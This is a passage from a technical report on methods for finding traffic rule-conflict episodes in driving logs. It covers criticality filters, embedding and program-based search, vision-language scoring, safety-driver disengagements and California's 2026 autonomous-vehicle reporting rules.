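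The confirmed events are still useful because reviewers labelled each one with 75 variables, including the evasive manoeuvre, visual obstructions and a written narrative. A searcher can use these labels to find drivers who steered instead of braking, without having to watch all 7,000 clips.

### Criticality scores for choosing training data

Developers of self-driving software use similar scores to find instructive moments in their logs. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, compared three families of score on more than 100,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset:

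- **Hand-written scores** combine jerk and yaw acceleration with converging paths, closeness to the road edge, distance from the lane centre and the number of road users nearby.
- **Model disagreement** measures how much five simple models, each trained to imitate drivers on a different 80 per cent of the data, differ in the action they predict.
- **Action rarity** measures how seldom drivers in the whole dataset chose that combination of acceleration and turning.

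Each family scored either single time steps or whole scenarios. A scenario's score usually came from its highest-scoring time steps. Guillen-Perez then trained a driving program with each score, sampling high-scoring time steps or scenarios more often, and tested the programs in simulation on 1,000 other scenarios.

| Score used to choose training data | Unit scored | Collisions | Red-light violations |
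|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| None, with an added imitation objective | – | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written | Time step | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Hand-written | Scenario | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| Model disagreement | Time step | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Model disagreement | Scenario | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Action rarity | Time step | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| Action rarity | Scenario | 9.0% | 5.0% |

The paper emphasises the fall in collisions from 16.0 to 5.5 per cent. The fairer baseline is probably 14.0 per cent, because the programs trained on weighted data also seem to have had the imitation objective, but the improvement is still large. Scoring time steps led to fewer collisions in every family, while scoring whole scenarios helped more with some longer-range measures, such as keeping to the route.

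This is only indirect evidence for a conflict search, because the experiment measured how well the programs drove, not what the high-scoring moments contained. Action rarity would probably miss a careful line crossing, because gentle acceleration and steering are common. The hand-written score includes distance from the lane centre, so it would pick up the crossing, but also every lane change. Model disagreement looks more promising because blocked lanes are uncommon, and models trained on different parts of the data may have learned different responses to them. A searcher could check this quickly by scoring a few known episodes.

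### Traffic conflicts on street cameras

For *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026), people annotated traffic conflicts, the road-safety term for near-collisions, in video from fixed cameras. They found 119 in 60 hours of video from five junctions in Bellevue (about 2 an hour) and 1,008 in 36 hours from three junctions in New York City (28 an hour).

Denser traffic most likely explains the gap. The number of possible encounters grows faster than the number of road users, since 10 road users at a junction make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. If encounters rose in proportion to pairs, slightly less than four times the traffic could explain a fourteenfold difference.

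The definition probably widens the gap. Khalili and colleagues required a visible response, such as braking, yielding or changing direction, but not an emergency one. People constantly slow down for each other at a crowded junction, and many of these everyday adjustments can qualify. The particular junctions may also matter, since there were only eight.

Differences in annotation could also contribute. A second person checked every record and agreed with the first on the participants in 93 per cent of cases and on the type of conflict in 89 per cent. But these figures cover only encounters that someone had already marked, so they don't show whether annotators used the same threshold for marking one in both cities.

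The study also tested automated search. For road users moving in any direction, the software calculates time to collision as

−(r · v) ÷ |v|²

where r is the position of one road user relative to the other and v is their relative velocity. Strictly speaking, this is the time until they are closest, and they may still pass at a safe distance. The software therefore treats a value below 1.5 seconds as supporting evidence only, and also checks the smallest gap, the reliability of the tracking and whether anyone visibly responded. It scored 0.84 in Bellevue and 0.80 in New York on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A search based on trajectory risk alone scored 0.74 and 0.71.

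None of this measures how often rules conflict. The annotators deliberately did not judge right of way, so the count can include encounters in which everyone followed the rules.

### Why danger is a poor guide to rule conflict

Suppose a driver stops behind the truck, waits until the road is clear and pulls round it across the solid line at 4 m/s. This may be a perfect example of a rule conflict, but neither filter would detect it. There is no oncoming car, so there is no encounter to measure. The driver accelerates and steers gently, and 4 m/s is below the minimum speed for SHRP 2's jerk and swerve triggers anyway.

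A driver who looks at a phone, notices a queue late and brakes at 0.7 g does set one off. Reviewers would rightly confirm a near-crash, but no rules conflicted, because the driver could have paid attention and slowed down earlier. All four combinations are possible:

| | Genuine rule conflict | No rule conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **High criticality** | A cow breaks through a hedge 50 m ahead of a car doing 90 km/h, and the driver swerves over the solid line because there is no room to stop | A distracted driver brakes hard behind a queue |
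| **Low criticality** | A driver waits for a clear road, then slowly crosses the solid line to pass a truck that fills the lane | A driver follows an empty lane |

A criticality filter returns the cases in the top row. These include the cow case, mixed in with a great many cases of distracted driving, but not the truck case. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because the careful crossing in the truck case looks much like ordinary driving on all five metrics.

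One trigger in the 100-Car study, named "Lane Solid", presumably responded to solid lane markings. Sudweeks lists 1,209 false alarms and only 8 valid triggers for it. Someone looking for near-crashes would drop this trigger, but its 1,209 rejected clips might be a better starting point for finding rule conflicts.

The filter also skews the evidence about priorities, because nearly every conflict it finds will be between avoiding a collision and some other priority. The results will therefore show little about how people rank making progress against obeying lane markings. Estimating what the triggers missed is a separate task that requires keeping some unflagged clips.

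### Where the filter still helps

Criticality filters work best for conflicts between safety and another rule under time pressure, as in the cow case. A search for rule violations would find the same swerve, but it could be hard to find among thousands of careless line crossings. A solid-line crossing within a second or two of a swerve trigger is a much stronger candidate than either signal alone.

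The formulas can also help to rank these candidates. Kaul and colleagues calculate the sideways acceleration needed to steer round an obstacle as 2 × sideways distance ÷ time², and cap it at 5 m/s², against 10 m/s² for braking. Suppose a driver reacts in one second and has to move 2.3 m sideways to clear a stationary, car-sized obstacle:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer round |
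|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 15 m | 20 m |
| 90 km/h | 56 m | 49 m |

At 36 km/h, a driver with enough room to steer round the obstacle also had enough room to stop, and so could have avoided it without crossing the line. At 90 km/h, only steering works if the obstacle is between 49 and 56 m away. On these assumptions, the stopping and steering distances are equal at about 70 km/h, so swerves on fast roads deserve review before swerves in town. Steering takes less distance if the obstacle blocks only part of the lane, because the driver doesn't have to move as far sideways.

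Clips for this purpose should start earlier than usual. SHRP 2 reviewers coded many variables from five seconds before the event that set off the near-crash. Five seconds is enough to show a swerve, but it may not show whether the driver had been speeding or following too closely for the previous half-minute. Without that, reviewers may not be able to tell whether an earlier lawful choice would have avoided the conflict.

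## Searching logs by description and by similarity

Rule checks and collision triggers find only what someone has already defined numerically. A searcher who has a good example of a rule conflict, or can describe one in a sentence, can use that as the query instead. Software can retrieve the episodes most like the example, turn the sentence into a program that runs over the log, or have a model that handles images and text score every clip. These methods are good at finding unusual scenes, but several of these systems ignore details, such as lane markings, that determine whether a scene contains a rule conflict.

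### Retrieving the neighbours of a known conflict

A scenario embedding represents an episode as a list of numbers, with similar episodes having nearby lists. Software first converts every episode in the log into such a list. The searcher then picks a confirmed conflict, such as a driver crossing a solid line to pass a double-parked truck, and retrieves its nearest neighbours, perhaps 50. People review these, and each newly confirmed conflict becomes a starting point for the next round. The search stops when a round finds few new conflicts.

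Similarity search tends to find episodes that resemble its starting example. A search that begins with a delivery truck will probably find vans and bin lorries, but not a fallen tree. It may also miss drivers who waited behind the truck, because their cars moved so differently from the one in the example. A searcher therefore needs at least one starting example for each choice a driver could make.

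The way the embedding is trained affects which episodes count as similar. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs* (Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues, 2025) represents each of 25,000 scenarios from the Boston part of nuPlan as a graph of road users and road segments, with links for relations such as "in front" or "must yield". During training, the software makes two altered copies of each graph by randomly deleting links and attributes and adding noise. It then adjusts the model to give both copies similar embeddings of 128 numbers.

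A scenario was closer to its own altered copy than to another scenario chosen at random in 99.99 per cent of tests. Mütsch and colleagues call this a fairly trivial requirement. The training method is also a drawback for a conflict search, because it teaches the model to treat a scene with one attribute missing as the same scene, and a rule conflict can depend on a single attribute.

*RealDrive* (2025) takes its embedding from a model that plans a car's path, so similarity reflects the decision the car faces more than the general pattern of traffic. This looks better suited to finding forced choices, but a planner that learned from drivers who treat solid and dashed lines alike may also fail to distinguish them.

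Chang, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Driving-RAG* that unusual scenarios tend to lie at the sparse edges of the embedding space, while ordinary ones cluster together. To speed up the search, they keep every scenario in the sparser regions but only 3 to 10 per cent of those in the densest ones. A conflict search should skip this thinning, because it could easily remove slow, careful line crossings.

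### When the nearest scene is the wrong one

Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, each from 0 to 1, for approach speed, waiting time and sideways movement. In all three episodes below, a truck fills the lane and the driver drives around it.

| Episode | Line | Speed | Wait | Sideways movement | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the confirmed conflict) | Solid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
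| B | Dashed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | Solid | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The search returns B before C, but only C is a conflict, because the driver in B could lawfully cross the dashed line. If the log contains many streets with dashed lines, scenes like B could fill all 50 places on the list.

Adding a fourth number, 1 for a solid line and 0 for a dashed one, moves B to a distance of 1.0 and leaves C at 0.5. This would work less well with 128 numbers, because differences of just 0.1 in each of the other 127 would give a distance of 1.13, which is more than the difference of 1 for the line.

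It is more reliable to retrieve the neighbours first and then remove those with the wrong kind of line. Chang, Ge and colleagues do something similar, discarding retrieved scenarios whose vehicle-to-vehicle or vehicle-to-lane relations differ from the original's.

Such a filter needs a record of the markings. The road segments in Mütsch and colleagues' graphs store a centreline, widths and a broad type, but not whether a line is solid, so A and B would look almost identical. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *Why Braking?*, do not use detailed maps, because these are often missing or unreliable. Their software describes each episode in words and makes an embedding of the text, which lets people search by typing a description. It might describe a car that slowed, veered left and passed close to a stationary object, which fits A, B and C equally well.

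The dashed-line scenes are still worth keeping for comparison. If drivers wait just as long behind trucks on those streets, the solid line probably wasn't why drivers waited on the other streets.

### Turning a description into a program

A written query can specify the fact that makes an episode relevant. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such queries, with 10,000 prompts about 1,000 Argoverse 2 logs, each 15 to 20 seconds long. For each prompt, a system must determine whether the scenario occurs in a given log and, if so, when it occurs and which road users are involved.

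Their own system, RefProg, gives a language model the prompt and a list of 28 functions, such as "turning", "stationary" and "in the same lane". The model combines these functions into a short program that filters the tracks, the recorded paths of all the objects. For "cars accelerating while changing lanes", the program selects the cars, then keeps those that are accelerating and changing lanes at the same time.

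The main score, HOTA-Temporal, counts only the moments when the description holds:

score = average of √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the total number of correct, false and missed detections. Association accuracy measures how consistently the system follows the same object. The score is averaged over 19 thresholds for how close a predicted position must be to the true one. If detection accuracy were 0.5 and association accuracy 0.8 at every threshold, the score would be 0.63, or 63 on the usual 100-point scale.

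| Method | Tracks | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every object, whatever the prompt | Human-checked | 13.3 |
| Match images of each object to the prompt | Software | 17.2 |
| RefProg | Software | 50.1 |
| RefProg | Human-checked | 64.8 |

Better tracks would add about 15 points to RefProg's score. The remaining shortfall of about 35 points comes mostly from faulty programs and from prompts that the functions can't express.

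The language model that Davidson and colleagues used to help build the benchmark often reversed relations. For example, it found cars in front of bicycles when the prompt was about bicycles in front of cars. It also left out conditions. A program for "bicycles traveling against traffic" found bicycles going the opposite way to the car but didn't check which side of the road they were on, so it would include cyclists riding lawfully in the opposite lane.

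The benchmark probably makes this approach look better than it is. A language model generated 9,880 of the prompts from combinations of the same 28 functions, and people wrote the other 120. Rule conflicts are more like the human-written prompts, because the 28 functions don't cover everything that makes them conflicts.

### A rule-conflict query as a chain of conditions

A query for drivers who cross a solid line to pass a parked truck shows where the gaps are. All six conditions have to hold at the moment the car is beside the truck:

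| Condition | RefAV function |
|---|---|
| 1. A truck moves less than 2 m during the log | `stationary` |
| 2. The truck is on a road, not in a car park | `on_road` |
| 3. The truck is more than 20 m from a junction | `near_intersection`, negated |
| 4. A moving car has the truck close on its right | `has_velocity` and `has_objects_in_relative_direction` |
| 5. The car is over a solid line | None |
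| 6. The truck leaves too little room to pass inside the lane | None |

The two missing functions are needed to distinguish a conflict from ordinary overtaking. The Argoverse 2 maps include lane markings, so a programmer could add the fifth condition. The sixth condition needs at least a rough comparison of the car's width with the space beside the truck. The later test for a compliant alternative can refine that comparison.

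The third condition stands in for the state of traffic lights, which Argoverse 2 doesn't record. A truck that waits at a red light for a whole 15-second log also counts as stationary. Excluding trucks near junctions removes most of these cases, along with any real conflicts there.

RefAV's "and" function joins conditions only if they hold at the same time, so the query can't be limited to cars that waited behind the truck and then crossed unless someone writes a function for the order of events. Finding drivers who wait and never cross requires a separate query for a car standing behind a parked truck. Even then, a log of 15 to 20 seconds would show only part of a long wait.

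As with collision triggers, looser thresholds miss fewer cases but produce more false alarms. Wu and colleagues also note this trade-off. For a rare conflict, it makes sense to start with loose conditions on distance and speed but strict ones on the line and the available room.

### Visual checks and self-repair

Several teams in a 2026 challenge based on RefAV tried to fix these weaknesses. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, added improvements one at a time and measured the results on validation data:

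| System | HOTA-Temporal | Timestamp balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Program written in one attempt | 22.1 | 67.2 |
| + repaired tracks | 24.0 | 67.5 |
| + sturdier functions and visual checks | 31.5 | 74.6 |
| + self-repair | 34.0 | 76.0 |
| + reworded prompts | 35.0 | 77.9 |

Timestamp balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of relevant moments that a system flags and the percentage of irrelevant moments that it does not flag. A system that flags everything scores 50.

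The largest gain came from changing the functions. Some now combine evidence from several frames, so one bad measurement matters less. Others send camera images to a vision-language model, which can recognise things that tracks don't contain, such as traffic-light states and road surfaces. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed. A similar visual function could check for a solid line where the map doesn't record one, although worn paint or a parked car could make the line hard to see.

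For self-repair, the software runs the program on a sample of logs and summarises the results, including the object types found and the share of logs with no results. The language model then revises the program if the results look wrong. This catches reversed relations that don't cause an error message.

However, self-repair could spoil a search for rare conflicts. The repair step treats a lack of results as a sign that thresholds may be too strict, but a correct query for a rare conflict should find nothing in nearly every log. If the model loosens the query until results appear, most of those results will be false alarms. Including a few known conflicts in the sample would give the model a better target than returning any results at all.

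*SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) requests a repair only when the program crashes, for up to five attempts. This avoids loosening a query that runs properly, but it also misses reversed relations. Before running the program, the system compares the prompt with camera images and keeps only the best-matching parts of each log.

This pre-filter raised the score from 40.2 to 48.3, and the full system reached 53.1. The gain is real but may be overstated, because the 40.2 comes from the paper's own run of the RefAV baseline, which originally scored 50.1. The full system also cut the time to search one log for one prompt from over 40 seconds to between 21 and 24. At 24 seconds per log, a single graphics card would still need about 28 days to search 100,000 logs. An image filter is more likely to detect a truck than the type of line beside it.

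More checking does not always help much. Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, used a coding agent to write the programs, a separate session to review them and a vision-language model to confirm each result. Their system scored 27.9, only 1.6 points above the RefProg baseline, while the winning team scored 38.5. The system discards any event the vision-language model doesn't confirm, so it misses conflicts the model fails to recognise.

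Scores from different years can't be compared. The RefProg baseline scored 50.1 in the original paper but only 26.3 on the 2026 leaderboard, so the 2026 winner's score of 38.5 doesn't mean that systems have got worse since the original paper.

### Scoring clips with a vision-language model

A vision-language model can also watch the clips without a specific query. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, used this method to select difficult driving scenes from the logs of the self-driving company Motional:

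1. They cut the logs into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds, with one front-camera image per second.
2. The model Gemini 3.1 Pro described each scene, summarised the car's behaviour and listed anything unusual.
3. It judged whether each unusual element had affected the car, then gave the clip a score from 1 to 10.
4. Experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72 per cent of them.
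5. For each confirmed clip, the experts marked the moment of decision and kept the 10 seconds before and after it.

The final dataset has 20,000 clips, so roughly 24,500 must have reached the experts. The section on yields covers Waymo's selection funnel.

The main criterion is that something unusual must have clearly changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake, wait or change lanes. This is a sensible filter for conflicts because it removes scenes in which something odd merely appears by the roadside. But it can also remove scenes in which a driver faces a conflict and carries on. For example, a driver who keeps a steady speed and squeezes past a cyclist, breaking the clearance rule to avoid holding up traffic, may show no visible reaction.

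The scoring guide lists a "severe rule conflict" only at 9 or 10, alongside imminent collisions and highly unusual hazards. About 80 of the final clips, or 0.4 per cent, scored that high. A search limited to those clips would miss milder conflicts, such as a driver calmly crossing a solid line to pass a truck. That fits the description for 5 or 6, which requires a clear change in behaviour but no near-collision. About 16,000 clips fall into that range. The label for stationary vehicles that block or narrow the lane, which includes double parking, would narrow them down better than the score.

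The front-camera view hides some of the reasons for a driver's choice. Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues (2026) note in *TaCarla* that front-facing cameras can't show an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. If a driver crosses a line to let an ambulance through, the clip may look like a needless violation. The camera may also miss a free lane beside the car, which could make a needless violation look forced.

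Motional's engineers filtered the logs before the model processed them. Normal driving made up only 44.3 per cent of the scenario types among the candidates, far less than in everyday driving. The model could not find any conflict that the filter had removed, and the number of clips found cannot be used to estimate how often such scenes occur per mile.

The finished dataset contains more useful evidence, including footage from the other cameras, a map, traffic-light states, and labels that rate alternatives to the car's recorded action as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. The "unsafe" label covers traffic violations as well as collision risks. A searcher could start with clips in which no alternative is labelled safe and check whether the recorded action also broke a rule.

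These labels also need checking. Before corrections, human reviewers agreed with 84.69 per cent of the model's explanations of the car's decisions but only 76.11 per cent of its assessments of alternatives. Without the recorded future path it had used for labelling, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered only 38.3 per cent of Huang and colleagues' questions about alternatives. Smaller models that they trained on the dataset scored above 80 per cent. An answer from a model without such training is therefore not enough to confirm a conflict.

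### Rare objects and rule conflicts

A simpler way to find unusual scenes is to count how often things appear. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, calculate the rarity of each element in an image as

rarity = log((N + α) ÷ (n + α))

where N is the total number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents extreme values. They add up the rarities in each image and adjust the total so that long lists of common objects don't score too highly. Gorgülü and colleagues use a similar formula for scenes from a driving simulator, averaging the rarity of the words in each scene's description.

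Suppose a set of 200,000 images contains 40,000 with trucks, 100,000 with solid lines and 2 with carousel horses. Without the constant and the length adjustment, the rarities are 1.6, 0.7 and 11.5. A truck blocking a lane beside a solid line scores 2.3, while a truck carrying a carousel horse along an open road scores 13.1. The formula ranks the second scene much higher, although only the first involves a conflict.

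This is not a fault in the original work, because Mao and colleagues were looking for rare objects so that they could test whether driving models had forgotten general knowledge during training. They took the top 1.25 per cent of images, about 2,500, and narrowed these to 1,000 by hand. The rare elements include police officers, ships and geese.

Counting combinations would work better, because trucks and solid lines are each common but a truck that leaves no room beside a solid line is rare. Someone would still have to choose the combinations that matter, which is much the same as writing the query.

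### What the benchmarks measure

Published results for these methods answer different questions, and none of them measures how many retrieved episodes are genuine rule conflicts.

| Work | What good results show |
|---|---|
| Mütsch and colleagues | The embedding captures common types of scenario |
| Davidson and colleagues, and the 2026 challenge | The system finds the objects and moments that match a description |
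| Huang and colleagues | Experts agree that something unusual changed the car's behaviour |
| Mao and colleagues | The selected images contain uncommon objects |

Benchmark scores also don't reflect how rare rule conflicts are. About 79 per cent of RefAV's prompts have a match in the log that comes with them, while almost no clips in an ordinary log contain a rule conflict. Suppose a system correctly classifies 80 per cent of clips with a conflict and 80 per cent of clips without one, which is close to the best balanced accuracy for whole logs in the 2026 challenge. Given 100,000 clips, 100 of which contain a conflict, it would find 80 of the conflicts and raise 19,980 false alarms. Reviewers would have to watch about 250 clips for each conflict they found.

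A second filter can make this manageable. If checking the line type and the room beside the truck removed 95 per cent of the false alarms without losing any conflicts, reviewers would watch about 1,080 clips, or 13 or 14 per conflict. They could estimate the search's precision by judging a random sample of the results, but this would not measure its recall.

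## Starting from safety-driver disengagements and other human interventions

Candidate episodes can also come from safety drivers, who sit at the wheel of automated test cars and take over when the car does something they won't accept. The log records the moment of this switch from automated to human control, called a disengagement. A disengagement may mark a rule conflict, because the car may have been following one rule when the driver decided that another mattered more.

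### What a disengagement records

The software can start a disengagement by handing back control when it detects a fault, and a safety driver can start one by steering, braking or pressing a button. California's old legal definition covered both, along with cases where a driverless car's automated system had to be switched off for safety (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

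A good test-fleet log shows who started the disengagement, the path the software planned for the next few seconds, and the path the human then drove. Logs of ordinary driving have no equivalent of the planned path, so they show only one response to a situation instead of two.

Software may hand control back to the driver because it can't find a path that satisfies all its fixed limits. These handovers are a less obvious place to look than driver takeovers, but this situation comes close to the definition of a rule conflict. They need checking, since the limits may include passenger comfort, or a map error may have ruled out a lawful path.

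### Sorting the takeovers

Many disengagements have nothing to do with rule conflicts, so a searcher should sort them before watching any video:

1. Remove hardware faults and software crashes, which usually leave a fault code just before the switch.
2. Remove planned handovers, such as those at the end of a test route or at the edge of the area where the software may drive.
3. Remove precautionary takeovers, in which the driver stepped in before the car had done anything wrong, for example outside a school at closing time.
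4. Score the software's planned path and the human's path against every rule in the set, and compare the results.

The third step is the hardest, because a takeover recorded as a "precaution" may have involved a real disagreement. Comparing the path the human drove with the path the software had planned is a better test than relying on the note. If the paths are similar, the takeover was probably precautionary. If they differ, the case should go on to the fourth step regardless of the note.

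That comparison has four main outcomes:

| Software's planned path | Human's path | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every rule | Keeps every rule | Precaution or a difference in style |
| Breaks a rule | Keeps every rule | Software error |
| Keeps every rule | Breaks a rule | Impatience, driver error or a rule missing from the set |
| Breaks one rule | Breaks a different rule | Candidate rule conflict |

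### A car waiting behind a stopped van

Suppose a test car stops behind a van that fills the lane, on a street with a solid centre line. There is no traffic light or queue ahead. After 40 seconds the safety driver takes over, pulls out two seconds later, spends five seconds over the line and returns to the lane. The software had planned to stay stopped for the next eight seconds. The progress rule lets a car wait up to 30 seconds behind a stationary obstacle.

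| Rule | Software's plan for the next 8 seconds | Human's path in the same 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Broken throughout | Broken for 2 seconds, then kept |
| Solid line | Kept | Broken for 5 seconds |
| Clearance from the van | Kept | Kept |
| Red light | Inactive | Inactive |

This is a candidate rule-conflict episode because the driver crossed the line to make progress, while the software would have given up progress to avoid crossing it. The comparison of their paths should start at the takeover, since the paths are the same for the 40 seconds before it.

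If the driver had taken over after 10 seconds, the software's plan would have broken no rules, because the wait would have been only 18 seconds. The same manoeuvre would then count as impatience. A searcher should therefore repeat the comparison with several waiting limits and note which candidates depend on which limit is used.

The software may have waited because it misclassified the van as the last vehicle in a queue, not because it prioritized not crossing the line over making progress. The driver's choice is still evidence, because the van did block the lane. But the driver was a trained employee who may have been following a company instruction to take over whenever the car holds up traffic.

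### Simulating what would have happened

A plan that covers eight seconds can't show whether the software would have driven around the van by itself soon afterwards. Engineers can estimate this by simulating the recorded scene from the moment of the takeover, with the same version of the software driving and models controlling the other road users.

Waymo used this method to study collisions in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The study counted 47 collisions and minor contacts over 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers. Eighteen happened on the road. The other 29 happened in simulations, most of which continued the drive as if the safety driver had not taken over.

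A conflict search can use the same simulations but looks for a different result. A run without contact is of little interest in a collision study, but in the van example it shows whether the car would have kept waiting or crossed the line. The van is the hardest part to model because the test car has driven away and its sensors may not show when the van moved. If the van would have left after another 10 seconds, waiting would have delayed the car very little.

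*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tests a more recent method on simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. The method predicts where the learning system would end up if it repeated its current action for a set number of steps. A screen shows this prediction to the human, who takes over if the path leads to trouble. The log then contains the prediction that the human rejected, which a searcher would otherwise have to reconstruct. This works less well for a car waiting behind a van, because repeating the current action leaves the car where it is.

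### Published causes and their reliability

Published breakdowns of disengagement causes are too coarse to identify rule conflicts. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements from companies' reports to California and attributed 64 per cent to machine-learning software, which recognises objects and plans the car's path. That group could include both a failure to see a traffic cone and a refusal to cross a solid line.

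The counts are also unreliable. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the state scrapped disengagement reports, describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation of automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The definition in the California State Assembly paper is narrower, covering detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. Two companies that interpreted the requirement differently could report very different numbers for the same driving.

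The California DMV concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That is a reasonable judgement about a safety statistic, but a search for rule conflicts needs different information. If a safety driver takes over to go round a van while the software is working normally, the intervention may reveal a lot about priorities between rules, even though it reveals little about system failures.

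### California's reports before and after April 2026

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads from December 2024 to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The California State Assembly paper reports that 4.192 million of those miles were driverless, which leaves about 4.8 million with a safety driver who could take over. Services with deployment permits, which allow commercial operation, did not have to report disengagements.

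On 28 April 2026 the state adopted new rules that replaced disengagement reports with several narrower ones. The final text of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and the matching California DMV rules for deployed services set out these four:

| Report | What triggers it | Which cars it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Test cars with a safety driver, and deployed cars that rely on a person to take over |
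| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless test cars and deployed cars |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and slows by at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Test cars only |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation by a car in automated mode | Test cars and deployed cars |

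Companies must also report collisions and miles travelled. The record is still short because police could issue notices only from 1 July 2026, and the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports.

System-failure reports are the closest replacement for disengagement reports, but they probably won't include the van case, because software that waits behind a van hasn't malfunctioned. The definition does include "degraded or inhibited" driving, so a company could choose to report an endless wait. Companies must give a cause in each report, and "construction" and "actions of other road users" are the most promising categories for a conflict search. Companies must report a failure even if a simulation predicted that it would have been harmless.

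Notices of noncompliance are more useful, since each one cites a rule that the car allegedly broke. An officer doesn't have to record which other rule the car might have been following, but the DMV can ask the company for video, sensor data and control commands. Notices will also leave out most cars that wait behind an obstacle, unless an officer treats the waiting as an offence.

When a car is immobilised, its software may have classified every way forward as forbidden. The immobilisation report gives the duration of the stop and its coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres), which is precise enough to look up the street's markings on a map. The report doesn't have to include the reason for the stop, so a searcher would still need the log.

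Hard-braking reports have the same weakness as other collision triggers, and they leave out most slow city streets. Even the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck would not qualify, because the car's braking peaked at 5 m/s² and a report requires more than that.

The new rules also require companies to certify that their software is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or others. If a car swerves over a solid line to avoid a child, a searcher could treat this clause as a written exception and call the conflict only apparent. But the clause is about the software's design, and it doesn't prevent an officer from issuing a notice for the swerve. It also doesn't settle the van case, where obeying the line conflicts with making progress and nobody is in danger.

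### Police direction on a California freeway

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a driverless Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November 2026. The officers were making a traffic break, which means they were holding back the traffic behind them. The day before, three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on US 101. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market.

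The traffic break was most likely only an apparent conflict between police direction and the ordinary rules of the road, which let a car use an open lane. Officers' directions take priority, and the car could have stayed behind them. The construction entries also look more like errors than choices between rules. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because its software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

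If a rule set leaves out police direction, the Waymo's mistake could go undetected as long as the car kept to its lane and the speed limit, while the human drivers correctly waiting behind the patrol cars would appear to break the progress rule on an open road. A search of freeway logs therefore needs a check for police vehicles holding back traffic, or at least a visual filter that flags them for review.

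The suspension may also produce new disengagements. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. If a car misreads a traffic break during these tests, the specialist can take over and leave a record of what the car should have done.

### Fleets with nobody at the wheel

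A driverless car has no safety driver to disagree with it, so this source shrinks as fleets move from testing to commercial service. The nearest substitute is a request for remote assistance. Under the California DMV rules, a remote assistant gives a car information, advice or revised goals when it meets a situation it can't manage, but doesn't drive it. (A remote driver does steer and brake.)

In the van case, a car might request permission to cross the line, and an assistant might approve. A log of this exchange could be better evidence than a disengagement, because the request shows which rule was stopping the car. The log would need to include the options the car offered, since an assistant who can only choose between "wait" and "cross" may have preferred something else.

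Requests for help also miss some episodes, because a car sends one only if it detects a problem. The Waymo at the traffic break may not have detected one. Outsiders will also find requests hard to study. California requires companies to describe what prompts a request and how quickly staff respond, but none of the regular reports covers the requests themselves.

Immobilisation reports will include some of the cases that assistants can't resolve. An incident from 2024, before California introduced these reports, shows what one might contain. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), a driverless Waymo returning to its depot came to a road closure and pulled over inside the coned-off area. Waymo said the only other route was a freeway, which its cars could then use only with a human driver. The company's safety rule and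 the closure may together have left the car no permitted route to the depot, although it could perhaps still have stopped lawfully before the cones.

Five more Waymos got stuck there. A searcher should treat the six cars as one event until the logs show that each faced the same choice. Similar caution applies to the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, which knocked out traffic lights. The California State Assembly paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by Waymo's fleet during the outage. Most of these were probably not rule conflicts, because California lets drivers treat a dark signal as an all-way stop and proceed in turn.

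### Corrections to learning robots

People also correct robots during training, and these corrections carry the same kind of signal as a disengagement. Cai and colleagues treat each correction as a preference for the human's action over the robot's, both at the moment of the takeover and at a number of predicted steps afterwards. If they use too few steps, the robot learns little about the danger ahead, but if they use too many, it learns to apply the correction in places where the human would have done something else.

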